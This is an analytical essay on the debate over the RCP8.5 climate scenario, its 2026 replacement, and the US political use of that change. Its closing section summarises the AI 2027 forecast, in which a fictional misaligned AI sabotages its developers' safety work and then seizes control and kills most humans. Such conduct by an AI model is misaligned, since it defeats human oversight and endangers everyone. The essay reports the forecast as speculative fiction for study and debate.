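Hausfather and Peters pointed out that global coal use seemed to have peaked, whereas RCP8.5 has it growing fivefold by 2100. Even a plateau would be very far from a fivefold increase. They relied on energy projections for the next two decades from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that bases them on countries' existing policies and targets. These projections were well below RCP8.5. Hausfather and Peters estimated that current policies would lead to about 3°C of warming by the end of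 the century, compared with about 5°C under RCP8.5. In their chart, they called SSP5-8.5 "highly unlikely" and SSP3-7.0, the average pathway without climate policy, "unlikely".

The IEA's projections ended in 2040, so they covered only a quarter of the time left until 2100. The 3°C estimate also assumes that governments will not abandon their policies and that energy trends will roughly continue after 2040. This forecast is reasonable, but there is much less evidence for its later decades than for its first two.

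Hausfather and Peters asked everyone from physical scientists to policymakers to "stop presenting the worst-case scenario as the most likely one". They feared that the habit encouraged defeatism and made climate action look more expensive than it is, because more emissions have to be cut when the baseline is very high.

Treating RCP8.5 as the expected future also exaggerates past progress. Skeptical Science's *Moving away from high-end emissions scenarios* puts the median scenario without climate policy at about 4°C when the RCPs came out. Before the 2015 Paris Agreement, the IEA had estimated 3.5°C and the research project Climate Action Tracker 3.6°C. A reader who compares the newer estimate of 3°C with RCP8.5's 5°C may conclude that policy and cheap renewables have already prevented 2°C of warming, but much of that apparent improvement comes from replacing an extreme baseline with a more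 typical one.

### The match with past emissions

Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy, all at the Woodwell Climate Research Center in the US, responded later in 2020 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They argued that scenarios are planning tools without likelihoods, and that comparing RCP8.5 with emissions that had not happened yet could not show it was misleading. They cared whether it was useful for decisions over the next few decades.

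"RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions" compares total CO₂ emissions since 2005, the last year of historical data in the RCPs, with the RCPs' own totals by 2020, 2030 and 2050. The totals include industrial emissions and emissions from land-use change, such as clearing forests. The paper uses observations up to 2020 and two IEA projections for later years, one based on current policies and the other on policies that governments had announced.

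RCP8.5 was within 1% of observed cumulative CO₂ emissions through 2020 and was the closest pathway to both IEA projections for 2030. By 2050, the projected totals lay between RCP8.5 and RCP4.5. Schwalm and colleagues still preferred RCP8.5 for 2050 as the more prudent choice, because the IEA figures leave out CO₂ that warming may release from natural sources. The match in totals does not support that preference, which is a judgement about risk.

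They denied that scenarios have likelihoods, but then defended RCP8.5 partly on its likelihood. Woodwell Climate Research Center's *“Worst case” CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk* quotes them as recommending RCP8.5 "both as an instrument to explore mean outcomes as well as risk". A pathway that represents the mean outcome is close to a forecast. They also called its emissions in 2100 "highly plausible" and cited a 2018 study by Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus that found a 35% chance of exceeding them.

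Hausfather and Peters replied in the same journal that the match relied heavily on very uncertain estimates of land-use emissions. Schwalm and colleagues had assumed that these emissions would rise, whereas they fall in the RCPs and SSPs. Hausfather and Peters calculated that cumulative emissions under both IEA projections were closer to RCP4.5 and RCP6 than to RCP8.5 in 2030 and 2050.

A pathway can match actual total CO₂ emissions but get the amounts from each source wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pathway has 38 billion tonnes of CO₂ a year from fossil fuels and 3 billion from land, and that the real figures are 36 and 5. Both add up to 41, but the pathway overestimates fossil emissions. That error matters for 2100 because the very high emissions late in RCP8.5 come mainly from energy.

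Schwalm and colleagues answered that the amount of CO₂ in the atmosphere is what counts, and that RCP8.5 matched observed concentrations most closely. They added that land-use emissions had repeatedly failed to peak when projected. This is a good reply for near-term warming, since a tonne of CO₂ has the same effect whether it comes from a forest or a power station, but it does not support using RCP8.5 as a baseline for the second half of the century.

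### Why the match does not extend to 2100

In this invented example, two pathways match past emissions equally well. Both start at 36 billion tonnes of CO₂ in 2005 and grow by 1.3% a year until 2020. One then keeps growing at that rate, while the other falls by 1% a year.

| Billion tonnes of CO₂ | Growth continues | Emissions fall after 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Total for 2006–2020 | 600 | 600 |
| Total for 2006–2030 | 1,069 | 1,013 |
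| Emissions in 2030 | 50 | 40 |
| Emissions in 2100 | 123 | 20 |

If two scenarios have the same emissions up to 2020, a perfect match with the record to that year can't show which one the world is following. In 2030, their annual emissions differ by a fifth, but their cumulative totals differ by only about 5%, because both totals include the shared years before 2020. Cumulative emissions are the right quantity for estimating how much CO₂ has built up, but they are slow to show a change in the emissions trend.

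The case for choosing RCP8.5 is also weaker in the near term because the pathways are still close together. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium notes that the projected impacts over the next two decades are similar in all the scenarios. A town planning for 2035 would therefore lose little by using either RCP8.5 or RCP4.5. The consortium concluded that RCP8.5 was still useful for planning to mid-century and that people should call it a high-emissions scenario instead of business as usual.

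Pedersen, van Vuuren and colleagues, in *Variability in historical emissions trends suggests a need for a wide range*, found that emissions had tracked the middle of the scenario ranges for three decades. During that time, short-term trends misled critics, who said the scenarios were too low when emissions grew fast and too high when they grew slowly. Pedersen and colleagues thought the high pathways increasingly unlikely if the long-term tendency continued, but they still wanted a wide range of scenarios.

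### Mann, Schmidt and carbon-cycle feedbacks

The climate scientist Michael Mann responded to the *Nature* article within days in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), stressing that the article was an opinion piece and not peer-reviewed research. He cited a 2016 article by Joeri Rogelj and colleagues, which had estimated 3.2°C of warming under current policies, with up to a 17% chance of more than 4.1°C.

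Mann thought even those figures might be too low because they left out carbon-cycle feedbacks, in which warming causes forests, soils or frozen ground to release more greenhouse gases. He cited that season's Australian bushfires, which by his account released roughly twice as much carbon as the country's fossil fuel use had over the previous year. The newest climate models also seemed to show more warming than the previous generation. He concluded that warming above 4°C was "very difficult to rule out" under business-as-usual policies, and added that 3°C would be catastrophic anyway.

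Hausfather and Peters were mainly disputing RCP8.5's emission pathway, rather than the possibility of severe warming. Moderate emissions can lead to severe warming if the climate responds strongly, and that risk deserves attention, but it doesn't make a fivefold increase in coal use more likely. Researchers can study the risk by combining a medium emission pathway with a sensitive climate and strong feedbacks, without presenting RCP8.5 as the result of current policy.

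In *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble*, Sarofim, Smith and colleagues (2024) ran 10,000 emission scenarios through a simple climate model. They based the scenarios on experts' probability estimates for population, economic growth and emissions per unit of output. They ran each scenario with about 1,000 different settings for uncertain quantities, including how much carbon the land and oceans absorb, which gave about ten million possible futures.

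Sarofim and colleagues found that only 0.03% of the emission scenarios they analysed had higher CO₂ emissions in 2100 than SSP5-8.5. The chance of exceeding a forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre was about 0.5%, roughly 18 times as high, largely because feedbacks can raise concentrations for the same emissions. They consider the 0.5% figure more relevant because climate models have mostly used RCP8.5 as a set of concentrations. Their median estimate of warming in 2100 was 2.8°C, with a 5–95% range of 1.7 to 4.2°C. Mann was therefore right that nobody could rule out warming above 4°C, and Hausfather and Peters were right that the pathway was very unlikely.

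The 0.03% is a rough estimate, because it corresponds to three scenarios out of 10,000, and Sarofim and colleagues acknowledge that such rare events are hard to estimate. It is also more than a thousand times smaller than the 35% that Schwalm and colleagues cited. Part of the gap probably reflects different assumptions about how quickly economies reduce their emissions per dollar of output. Christensen and colleagues focused on uncertainty in economic growth, whereas the experts behind the later scenarios also estimated future changes in emissions per dollar.

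Gavin Schmidt, a climate modeller at NASA, doubted that the argument over the label "business as usual" mattered much. In *BAU wow wow*, Schmidt (2020) proposed judging a scientific criticism by the edits it requires, from "a sentence or two" to rewriting every paper from scratch. If the only result was that people stopped using the label, he wrote, that was "fine with me, but just not very substantive".

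Schmidt is probably right about studies of how rainfall responds to strong forcing, because correcting a sentence would not change their results. The problem is bigger for a study that measures the benefits of climate policy against RCP8.5, as the 2018 US assessment did, because its headline number may be wrong and it may need a different baseline.

### Uses for an unlikely pathway

Several defenders of RCP8.5 accepted that its emissions were unlikely. The Center for Progressive Reform's *RCP 8.5 Is Fine, Actually* calls them unlikely but says the scenario is important for modelling impacts, particularly at local scales. Scientific American quotes the climate scientist Bob Kopp as calling the pathway "very useful" because researchers want to know how models simulate a world 5°C warmer.

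Besides giving a clear signal, a high pathway helps researchers fit what Sarofim and colleagues call damage functions, formulas that relate warming to losses such as lower harvests or flooded buildings. Researchers fit these formulas to model results, and some methods cannot extend them beyond the hottest scenario modeled. With a very hot run, researchers can estimate losses at 2, 3 and 4°C from the same set of results and report damage per degree, which does not depend on how likely the hot scenario is.

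A model run that gets very hot by 2100 can also stand in for a later date. Most climate model runs stop in 2100, but warming may continue after that. In the analysis by Sarofim and colleagues, the chance of exceeding 8.5 watts per square metre rises from 0.5% in 2100 to about 7% in 2150 and 20% in 2300. The substitution is imperfect because sea level and ice sheets respond slowly, and by 2150 they would have had longer to change than in a run that reaches the same temperature by 2100.

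These later dates matter to anyone who builds dams, bridges or sea walls. Suppose a city can spend an extra $3 million to raise a bridge, which would avoid $100 million of damage if forcing exceeds 8.5 watts during the bridge's lifetime. If the bridge has to last until 2100, the chance of that is 0.5% and the expected saving is $0.5 million, less than the cost of raising it. If it has to last until 2150, the chance is 7% and the expected saving is $7 million, so raising it is worth the cost on this measure. A planner who treated RCP8.5 as the expected future would be willing to spend almost $100 million.

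A planner can stress-test a bridge against RCP8.5 without knowing how probable the scenario is, but needs a rough probability to decide how much to spend on preventing a failure. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium says emergency planners may value RCP8.5 because they prepare for improbable disasters, while government and industry planners who want likely outcomes may avoid it.

Sarofim and colleagues suggest that a high-end scenario for general climate analysis should have at least a 1% chance of occurring, though they accept that others could choose a different threshold. They put the chance of forcing reaching 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100 below 1%, and the chance of it reaching 7 watts at about 7%. Their results support using a somewhat lower pathway than RCP8.5 as the usual high case for this century and keeping RCP8.5 for particular purposes.

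### Which scenarios still fit

The critics also examined which published scenarios were still consistent with events. In *Plausible 2005–2050 emissions scenarios project between 2°C and 3°C of warming*, Pielke, Burgess and Ritchie (2022) were able to test 1,164 of 1,311 scenarios from the databases behind the IPCC's last two assessments. They compared the growth of each scenario's CO₂ emissions from fossil fuels and industry with observations for 2005–2020 and with an IEA projection to 2050. They called a scenario plausible if its annual growth rate differed from these by less than 0.1 percentage points, or by less than 0.3 in a looser version.

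Only 35 scenarios passed the strict test, and 104 passed the looser one. Warming in these scenarios was between 2 and 3°C in 2100, with a median of 2.2°C. SSP5-8.5 and SSP3-7.0 were both far outside the range. According to Eos, the earlier study that Pielke and colleagues built on had similarly found that the IPCC's trajectories overshot actual energy emissions over 15 years.

When Pielke and colleagues dropped the IEA projection and used only observations for 2005–2020, 266 scenarios passed the looser test, and a few of them led to more than 3°C. Annual emissions in 2100 reached 60 to 80 billion tonnes at the top of the range, compared with less than 40 billion when the IEA projection was included. With data only up to 2019, before the pandemic, the top of the range was 70 to 100 billion tonnes. Pielke and colleagues wrote that the implausibility of more than 3°C depends on the IEA being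 right that emissions will at most level off. The past record alone therefore could not settle the matter for either the critics or Schwalm and colleagues.

The IEA had repeatedly revised its figures downwards, which gave some reason to trust its projection or even to think it too high. But Pielke and colleagues accepted that scenarios above 3°C would become plausible again if the world reduced its dependence on fossil fuels more slowly than projected. They also left out land-use emissions, which had been central to the earlier exchange. Many of the scenarios they judged plausible rely on removing large amounts of CO₂ from the air, and they did not check whether that is feasible.

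Their definition of "plausible" excludes any scenario that has already diverged from reality, even if emissions could later return to its level, because the world would then have followed a different path. This makes sense for judging the whole sequence of events a scenario describes. It is less relevant to whether forcing could reach 8.5 watts per square metre by another route, as it does in SSP5-8.5 with a society very unlike that of RCP8.5.

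The median of 2.2°C isn't a forecast either. Pielke and colleagues attached no probabilities to individual scenarios, and the median depends on which scenarios modellers happened to publish. Their range also assumes a typical climate response to emissions, and they note that warming could exceed 3°C even with emissions in the plausible range if the climate turns out to be more sensitive.

### The wording of the Sixth Assessment

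The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report addressed the dispute in two of its volumes. In the 2021 volume on physical science, Working Group I wrote that "no likelihood is attached to the scenarios assessed in this Report", a statement Pielke and colleagues quote. A few pages later, it wrote that the likelihood of high-emission scenarios such as RCP8.5 or SSP5-8.5 "is considered low". Sarofim and colleagues quote the reason it gave, "recent developments in the energy sector". The same passage describes IEA projections based on stated policies as roughly in line with RCP4.5, RCP6 and SSP2-4.5.

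The two statements look contradictory, and each side of the dispute can quote the one that suits it. Working Group I was probably reporting what other researchers thought, without assigning probabilities of its own. It also continued to use SSP5-8.5 as one of its five main scenarios. Elsewhere in the report, the IPCC defines "low-likelihood, high impact outcomes" as those whose probability is low or not well known but whose effects could be very large. It considers them because they may be "material risks" even when they are not the most likely result.

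Working Group III, which covers ways of reducing emissions and whose authors include many scenario developers, concluded more directly in 2022 that high-end scenarios had become considerably less likely since the previous assessment but could not be ruled out. It also stated that RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 were not typical business-as-usual projections and were useful only as high-end, high-risk scenarios. In 2026, the designers of the next set of scenarios went further and judged the emission levels in SSP5-8.5 implausible.

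## The retirement of RCP8.5 in 2026 and how politicians read it

In April 2026, ScenarioMIP published the plan for the scenarios that will replace SSP5-8.5 and the others in its set. Van Vuuren and colleagues wrote in the plan that the high emission levels of the previous round "have become implausible", and they set the top of the new range well below those levels. Some readers took this as evidence that climate policy was working, others as an admission that climate science had been wrong.

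### The new set

The designers worked on the seven scenarios for almost three years. They met in Reading, UK, in June 2023, presented their first ideas to other researchers in two webinars, sent a draft to an advisory group of about 80 people and opened later versions to public review. They named the scenarios after their emissions. The old names contained a forcing level, which some readers mistook for a temperature.

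Van Vuuren and colleagues give three reasons for dropping the old high end: the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and the recent trend in emissions. When RCP8.5 came out, clean energy was expensive in most countries and emissions were growing fast. Growth has since flattened, and Carbon Brief notes that emissions over the past ten years have followed RCP4.5 more closely than RCP8.5. Renewables would stay cheap even if governments repealed their climate laws. Hausfather argues that a rollback would therefore no longer lead to the coal use that RCP8.5 assumes.

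The paper's conclusion about the old emission levels is a judgement, not a calculated probability. It applies only to emissions, not to how strongly the climate responds to them.

The bottom of the range also changed. The lowest pathways of the previous round required emissions to fall quickly from 2020, which did not happen, and Van Vuuren and colleagues now consider some overshoot of 1.5°C unavoidable. Even the Very Low scenario peaks at about 1.8°C before warming declines.

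ScenarioMIP released the final emissions data on 1 September 2026. Temperatures quoted before then, including those in the April paper, come from illustrative curves. Hausfather ran the final emissions through 841 versions of a simple climate model, which differ in how strongly the climate and the carbon cycle respond:

| Scenario | Main assumption | CO₂ in 2100 (billion tonnes a year) | Total CO₂, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100, °C (5–95% range) |
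|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back climate policy | 55 | 3,820 | 3.3 (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-Low | As High until mid-century, then deep cuts | −1 | 2,566 | 2.8 (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 34 | 2,814 | 2.9 (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-to-Low | As Medium until 2040, then gradual cuts | −9 | 1,757 | 2.3 (1.7–3.3) |
| Low | Warming likely stays below 2°C | −9 | 673 | 1.8 (1.3–2.7) |
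| Low-to-Negative | Later cuts, then large removals of CO₂ | −25 | 384 | 1.7 (1.2–2.5) |
| Very Low | 1.5°C in 2100 with as little overshoot as plausible | −6 | 310 | 1.6 (1.1–2.5) |
| *SSP5-8.5, for comparison* | *No climate policy, rapid growth on fossil fuels* | *126* | *about 7,600* | *4.6 (3.5–6.2)* |

A negative figure means people remove more CO₂ from the air than they emit. Modelling centres are now running the scenarios on full climate models, which may give somewhat different temperatures. In the final data, High stayed at about 3.3°C and Medium rose from 2.8 to 2.9°C.

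The highest scenario in each of the three previous generations of climate modelling led to 4.6 to 4.9°C of warming in 2100, according to Hausfather. The High scenario emits about half as much CO₂ over the century as SSP5-8.5, and about three quarters as much as SSP3-7.0, the average no-policy pathway of the last round. Its story is closer to the original RCP8.5, with a divided world in which countries put their own security first. The modelling teams found that a rich, fast-growing world could produce similar and often slightly higher emissions. They preferred the divided world because its people would find it harder to adapt, which makes it more useful for studying impacts.

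Under the Medium scenario, annual CO₂ emissions decline from about 40 billion tonnes now to 34 billion in 2100. Warming passes 2°C around 2050 and 3°C around 2110.

Climate models will now run to at least 2150, and the high end looks less reassuring over that longer period. Hausfather puts the chance of exceeding 4°C by 2150 at about 60% under High and 25% under Medium, and the chance of exceeding 5°C under High at roughly 20%. Most models will also calculate the CO₂ concentration from emissions instead of taking it as an input, so the projected range will reflect the carbon-cycle feedbacks that worried Mann in 2020.

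### How much of the fall is progress

The outlook for 2100 is much better under the Medium scenario than under RCP8.5. In May 2026, Hausfather and colleagues tried to estimate how much of that difference reflected a real improvement.

Their figures imply warming of about 4.5°C under RCP8.5, and the illustrative Medium scenario gave 2.8°C. The difference is 1.7°C. It would measure progress only if the world had been heading for RCP8.5, which was unlikely even without climate policy. As a better starting point, they took the no-policy scenarios in the database behind the IPCC's last report, which average about 3.5°C:

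From RCP8.5: 4.5 − 2.8 = 1.7°C

From the average no-policy scenario: 3.5 − 2.8 = 0.7°C

The remaining 1.0°C, about three fifths of the apparent improvement, is only the distance between RCP8.5 and a typical no-policy scenario.

The larger figure also depends on which version of the old scenario a writer uses. Hausfather's runs in September put RCP8.5 at 4.9°C and SSP5-8.5 at 4.6°C. The fall to the final Medium scenario is 2.0°C from RCP8.5 and 1.7°C from SSP5-8.5. The smaller figure becomes 0.6°C if the no-policy average stays at 3.5°C.

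Hausfather and colleagues stress that nobody can know where the world would have gone, and that it could have been outside the published range. The average of that range is not weighted by probability. The database dates from 2022, and some of its scenarios already include part of the fall in clean energy costs since 2011, which would make the starting point slightly too low and understate the progress. Climate Action Tracker lowered its figure for 2100 by 1.0°C, from 3.6°C in 2015 to 2.6°C in 2026. The evidence therefore seems to support a fall in projected warming of between 0.6 and 1.0°C.

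Even this range comes from comparing two projections. The starting point assumes no climate policy, and Medium assumes no new policy after 2025. A forecaster in 2011 would have expected governments to adopt some climate policy, and a forecaster today would expect them to change it again, so a true forecast could have fallen by more or less than 0.7°C.

The calculation also does not separate the effects of policy from those of technology. Hausfather and colleagues acknowledge that clean energy would probably have become cheaper without the Paris Agreement, but governments helped to make it cheap. Solar power, their example, benefited from US government research in the 1970s, subsidies in Germany and Japan in the 1990s and 2000s, and more recently Chinese investment.

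Pielke disputes that there was much progress to measure. His *No, RCP8.5 Did Not Become Implausible Because of Climate Policy* attributes the gap between RCP8.5 and reality to "a false assumption baked into the scenario from the start", that the world would return to coal. He argues that the scenario was never plausible because it needs five times the world's proven coal reserves, so climate policy cannot have made it implausible.

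Chris Smith, who helped design the new scenarios, disagrees. He told Carbon Brief that RCP8.5 "wasn't an implausible future" in 2010 and became implausible because the world slowed the growth of emissions. Hausfather and colleagues concede that a tripling of emissions by 2100 may never have been particularly plausible, but think a doubling was possible.

Pielke's argument is strong against the 1.7°C figure, which Hausfather and colleagues also reject. It challenges the 0.7°C figure only because he says that all the RCPs and SSPs assume a return to coal. If the typical no-policy scenario also assumed too much coal, 3.5°C was too high a starting point. With a starting point of 3.2°C, for example, the fall would be only 0.4°C. The estimates that the International Energy Agency and Climate Action Tracker made before the Paris Agreement lend some support to 3.5°C, though they may also have assumed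 too much coal.

### The executive order and the president's post

US conservatives had criticised the use of RCP8.5 well before the new scenarios appeared. In 2023, the Heritage Foundation, a think tank, published Project 2025, a policy programme for a second Trump term. It proposed that the Environmental Protection Agency stop using "unrealistic climate scenarios, including those based on RCP8.5". In May 2025, the White House issued an executive order on "gold-standard science". Carbon Brief reports that the order listed RCP8.5 among examples of how the previous government had used scientific information "in a highly misleading manner".

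The order described the scenario fairly accurately. It called RCP8.5 a worst case, noted that its coal use exceeds estimates of recoverable reserves, and said that scientists had warned against presenting it as a likely outcome. Its accusation against the agencies is weaker because, by its own account, they had used RCP8.5 to assess the effects of a "higher" warming scenario, which is a proper use of a high pathway. The 2018 national assessment, which measured the benefits of climate policy against RCP8.5, would have supported the accusation better.

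On 16 May 2026, President Trump posted "GOOD RIDDANCE!" on Truth Social. He wrote that the "United Nations TOP Climate Committee just admitted" that its own projections, which he identified as RCP8.5, were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" He presumably meant the IPCC.

Several newspapers and websites repeated the claim about the IPCC or added to it. According to Carbon Brief, the *New York Post* wrote that the IPCC had "quietly adjusted" its scenarios, and the *Daily Caller* credited the change to "IPCC researchers". *The Australian* reported that scientists had "quietly scrapped the apocalyptic forecasts". The process was largely open, with webinars and public reviews.

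The mistake also appeared outside the outlets that support Trump. The Miami Herald reported that the IPCC "seems ready to drop its most extreme scenario" and credited global efforts to slow climate change, nearly the opposite of Trump's message. It also wrote that the scenario "predicted" what would happen if nobody curbed greenhouse gases. In Denmark, people debated for weeks whether the IPCC had abandoned or rejected SSP5-8.5, according to *Betydningen af udfasningen af SSP5 8.5 og anvendelsen af klimascenarier i Klimaatlas* (2026), a note by the Danish Meteorological Institute (DMI) on what the retirement means for its climate atlas.

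The IPCC responded within days. In a statement quoted by Carbon Brief, it said that the April paper belongs to the research literature and that the IPCC "does not own the scenarios" in that paper or in the last IPCC report. The World Climate Research Programme, another UN body, coordinates the scenario work. Van Vuuren told Carbon Brief that the designers had consulted the IPCC but treated its input like "any other review comment".

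Trump's post therefore named the wrong organisation, and no organisation had made the admission he described. Van Vuuren and colleagues wrote that the emission levels had *become* implausible, but they did not retract the work from 2011.

The confusion about the IPCC is easier to understand because it published its own scenarios in 1990 and 2000, and only later left the work to researchers. Its statement about ownership is correct, but does not address the complaint Pielke and Ritchie had made for years that IPCC reports helped make RCP8.5 the standard picture of a world without climate policy.

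The critics were right about the mislabelling. Carbon Brief acknowledges in its fact-check that "some research papers" called RCP8.5 business as usual, and quotes van Vuuren calling the label incorrect. "Some" understates the problem, since Hausfather had found the label in hundreds of papers, and government reports used it too. Eos correctly replied to Trump that scientists had been pointing out for years that RCP8.5 was never meant as a forecast, but they had to keep pointing it out because so many of their colleagues used it as one.

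### The proposal to amend the national climate assessment

The argument then moved into US administrative procedure. A 1990 law requires the government to produce a National Climate Assessment at least every four years, and officials use it for much of their climate planning. On 25 August 2026, the US Global Change Research Program, which prepares the assessments, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy proposed to amend the fifth assessment, from 2023. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) hosts the text on its website but did not issue it.

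The notice states that the assessment's high-emission scenarios do not represent "plausible policy-relevant baseline futures" (quoted in Frazin, 2026, *Trump Administration Proposes Changes To Biden-Era Climate Report*). Federal agencies are not to treat the worst case as "expected, likely, baseline, business-as-usual, central, or policy-relevant".

Matthew Wielicki, the director of the research program, explained the purpose in an interview with the Daily Wire, a conservative news site. He said high-emission scenarios had been stress tests for climate models but "became kind of the business as usual idea". This is a reasonable short history, but he then repeated Trump's mistake by saying that the IPCC had "admitted this". Olohan, the interviewer, writes in *White House Ditches Outdated Climate Nightmares For Real-World Policy* that under the amendment, agencies should attach warnings to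 findings based on the worst case and may not use it as the baseline for funding, regulation or infrastructure.

In *The Worst Case Is Still on the Table*, the climate scientist Andrew Dessler (2026) wrote that the amendment basically removes references to the highest scenarios. That overstates the change, since the assessment's findings would remain, with warnings and limits on their use.

In *Comment on proposed amendment to the Fifth National Climate Assessment*, the sea-level scientist Bob Kopp (2026) asked the government to withdraw the proposal. He agreed that RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 are not expected, likely or central scenarios, but pointed out that the assessment never called them that. It labels them "Very High", RCP6 and SSP3-7.0 "High", and RCP4.5 and SSP2-4.5 "Intermediate". The amendment calls RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 "high", so it misstates the wording it is meant to correct. The labeling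 was a real problem in the 2018 assessment, but the 2023 assessment uses better labels.

Kopp's main objection concerns the last item on the notice's list, "policy-relevant". The other terms describe a scenario's probability or its role in a comparison, but an improbable scenario can still be relevant to policy if its effects would be severe.

The amendment could also cast doubt on findings about ordinary levels of warming. Much of the assessment's chapter on physical science reports what happens at 1.5, 2, 3 or 4°C of warming, regardless of the emissions that cause it. To study how 3°C affects rainfall, researchers find the years in each model run that are 3°C warmer than before industrialisation, then compare those years across models. Some models warm slowly and reach the higher levels before 2100 only under a very high pathway, so leaving out that pathway would leave fewer models to compare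 at those levels. If agencies attach a warning to every finding that uses RCP8.5, some of the warnings will be on results for 2°C, which the Medium scenario passes around the middle of this century.

Sea level is a similar case. The climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2026) explains that ice sheet modellers used the results of earlier climate models for RCP8.5 and RCP2.6 to bracket the possibilities. A planner cannot simply drop the upper half of such a study and wait for a replacement. DMI chose a different course from the US government and will keep using the existing scenarios in its climate atlas until the new ones are ready. It still considers high scenarios relevant for long-term investments and critical infrastructure.

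The proposal also treats the two ends of the range differently, which a government concerned only about improbable scenarios would not have done. Kopp cites probabilistic projections with a 0.5% chance that forcing in 2100 exceeds 8.5 watts per square metre and a 1% chance that it stays below 2.6. The assessment's lowest scenario has a forcing of only 1.9 watts, so Kopp considers it even less likely than the highest. Van Vuuren and colleagues revised both ends of their range. Yet Pacenza, Stoll and Chernila (2026) observe in *Trump Administration Moves to Amend National Climate Study* that the amendment prescribes no caveat for the lowest scenario.

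A coalition of state attorneys general also objected to the procedure, complaining that the public had only 15 days to comment on changes to a 2,000-page report, with a word limit and no promise of a reply. The amendment did not appear to have been peer reviewed or to name the people who wrote it, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration Interference on Climate Assessment, Supports Scientists* (2026). Kopp wanted the new scenarios considered in the sixth assessment instead. But Pacenza and colleagues report that the administration had stopped work on that assessment in April 2025 and dismissed the people drafting it.

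### Whether High is the next forecast

Pielke had criticised the High scenario while it was still a draft. In AEI's *The Apocalypse Machine Rolls On*, he objected that its designers had not formally assessed plausibility, so readers could not tell how they had identified the highest plausible scenario. He suspected that researchers simply wanted the most extreme scenario they could get.

He is right that there was no formal assessment. Van Vuuren and colleagues also concede that fossil fuel use in the High scenario considerably exceeds the world's estimated reserves. They compare it with total resources instead, as the defenders of RCP8.5's coal use do.

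High is nevertheless much less extreme than the scenario it replaces. In the same climate model, it leads to 3.3°C of warming, compared with 3.7°C for SSP3-7.0, which suggests that its forcing is below 7 watts per square metre. In the projections that Kopp cites, forcing has a 5% chance of exceeding 7.1 watts. On that evidence, the chance of forcing at least as strong as High's is more than 5%, which is at least ten times the chance of reaching the RCP8.5 level.

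Van Vuuren and colleagues, who designed the High scenario, write that its trends "may not be the most likely". They also rule out using it as the no-policy reference for the other scenarios, which is how many researchers had used RCP8.5. Readers who still treat High as the expected future will make a smaller error for 2100 than they would have with RCP8.5. High differs from Medium by 0.4°C that year, compared with 2.0°C for RCP8.5. The mistake would matter more for a sea wall that has to last until 2150, because High and Medium diverge further after 2100.

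Medium is probably the easier one to mistake for a forecast. It assumes that present policies continue, its name suggests a middle estimate, and its 2.9°C of warming is within the 2.5 to 3°C that van Vuuren told Carbon Brief the world is now on course for. Hausfather warns against reading it that way. He expects governments to keep strengthening their policies, as they have for two decades, though he notes that the US has weakened its own under Trump. If he is right about the general direction, the most likely outcome is below 2.9°C.

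## How AI 2027 was built and what its date meant

The new climate scenarios' designers left others to judge how probable each one is. AI 2027 set its story in the year that one of its team's own forecasts gave for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the team defines as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. By publication, that forecast had shifted to the following year, but the date in the story stayed the same.

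### The story and its supplements

AI 2027 is a website whose main text covers mid-2025 to October 2027. The text moves in steps of several months at first and month by month from January 2027, then splits into two endings. A panel beside the text gives numerical forecasts for the part of the story the reader has reached. Readers can open boxes that explain the reasoning. Five supplements cover computing power, timelines (when AI will be able to take over coding), takeoff (how fast AI will improve after that), the goals AI systems might have, and security.

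The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds AI to speed up AI research. By early 2026, its systems speed up algorithmic progress by 50%. China begins to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026 and steals OpenBrain's newest model in February 2027. In March, OpenBrain has AI that codes better than any human, and each generation of AI then helps build the next one faster. By September, a model called Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, but it is misaligned, meaning it has goals its developers did not intend. Researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their safety work, a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, the committee decides not to, and misaligned AI gradually takes control of almost everything and kills nearly all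 humans with a biological weapon in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain switches to a safer way of building AI, and humans stay in control.

Kokotajlo and colleagues date four milestones in the race ending. A superhuman coder, an AI that can do the best human coder's job faster and is cheap enough to run in many copies, arrives in March 2027. AI that can do the same for all AI research follows in August, AI vastly better than the best human researcher in November, and superintelligence in December.

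Lifland told AXRP that the team worried a single ending would make them look more confident than they were. They also tried for a while to write a hopeful ending in which making AI safe takes longer than two or three months, but could not find a version of world politics that seemed realistic. The story splits only in October 2027, seven months after the superhuman coder arrives, so the two endings reflect the team's uncertainty about the outcome but not about when the coder would arrive.

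### How the team wrote it

Kokotajlo had published a similar story in 2021, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, presents the new scenario as its promised sequel. Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen, a former AI safety researcher, joined about six months later, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, worked part-time on computing power and security. Alexander spent much less time on the project than the others but rewrote several drafts.

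The team wrote one period at a time, asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending. Then they discarded the draft and started again. In the foreword to the PDF edition, Kokotajlo and colleagues say that they did this many times and that "much of this is guesswork".

They also drew on feedback from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play out the development of AGI. The exercise described on the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page takes eight to fourteen people about four hours. It starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. The exercises could therefore help the team imagine how governments and companies might react, but they could not test whether such AI would exist by April 2027. In some exercises the AI did what people intended, in others it was misaligned, and a few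 escalated into a third world war.

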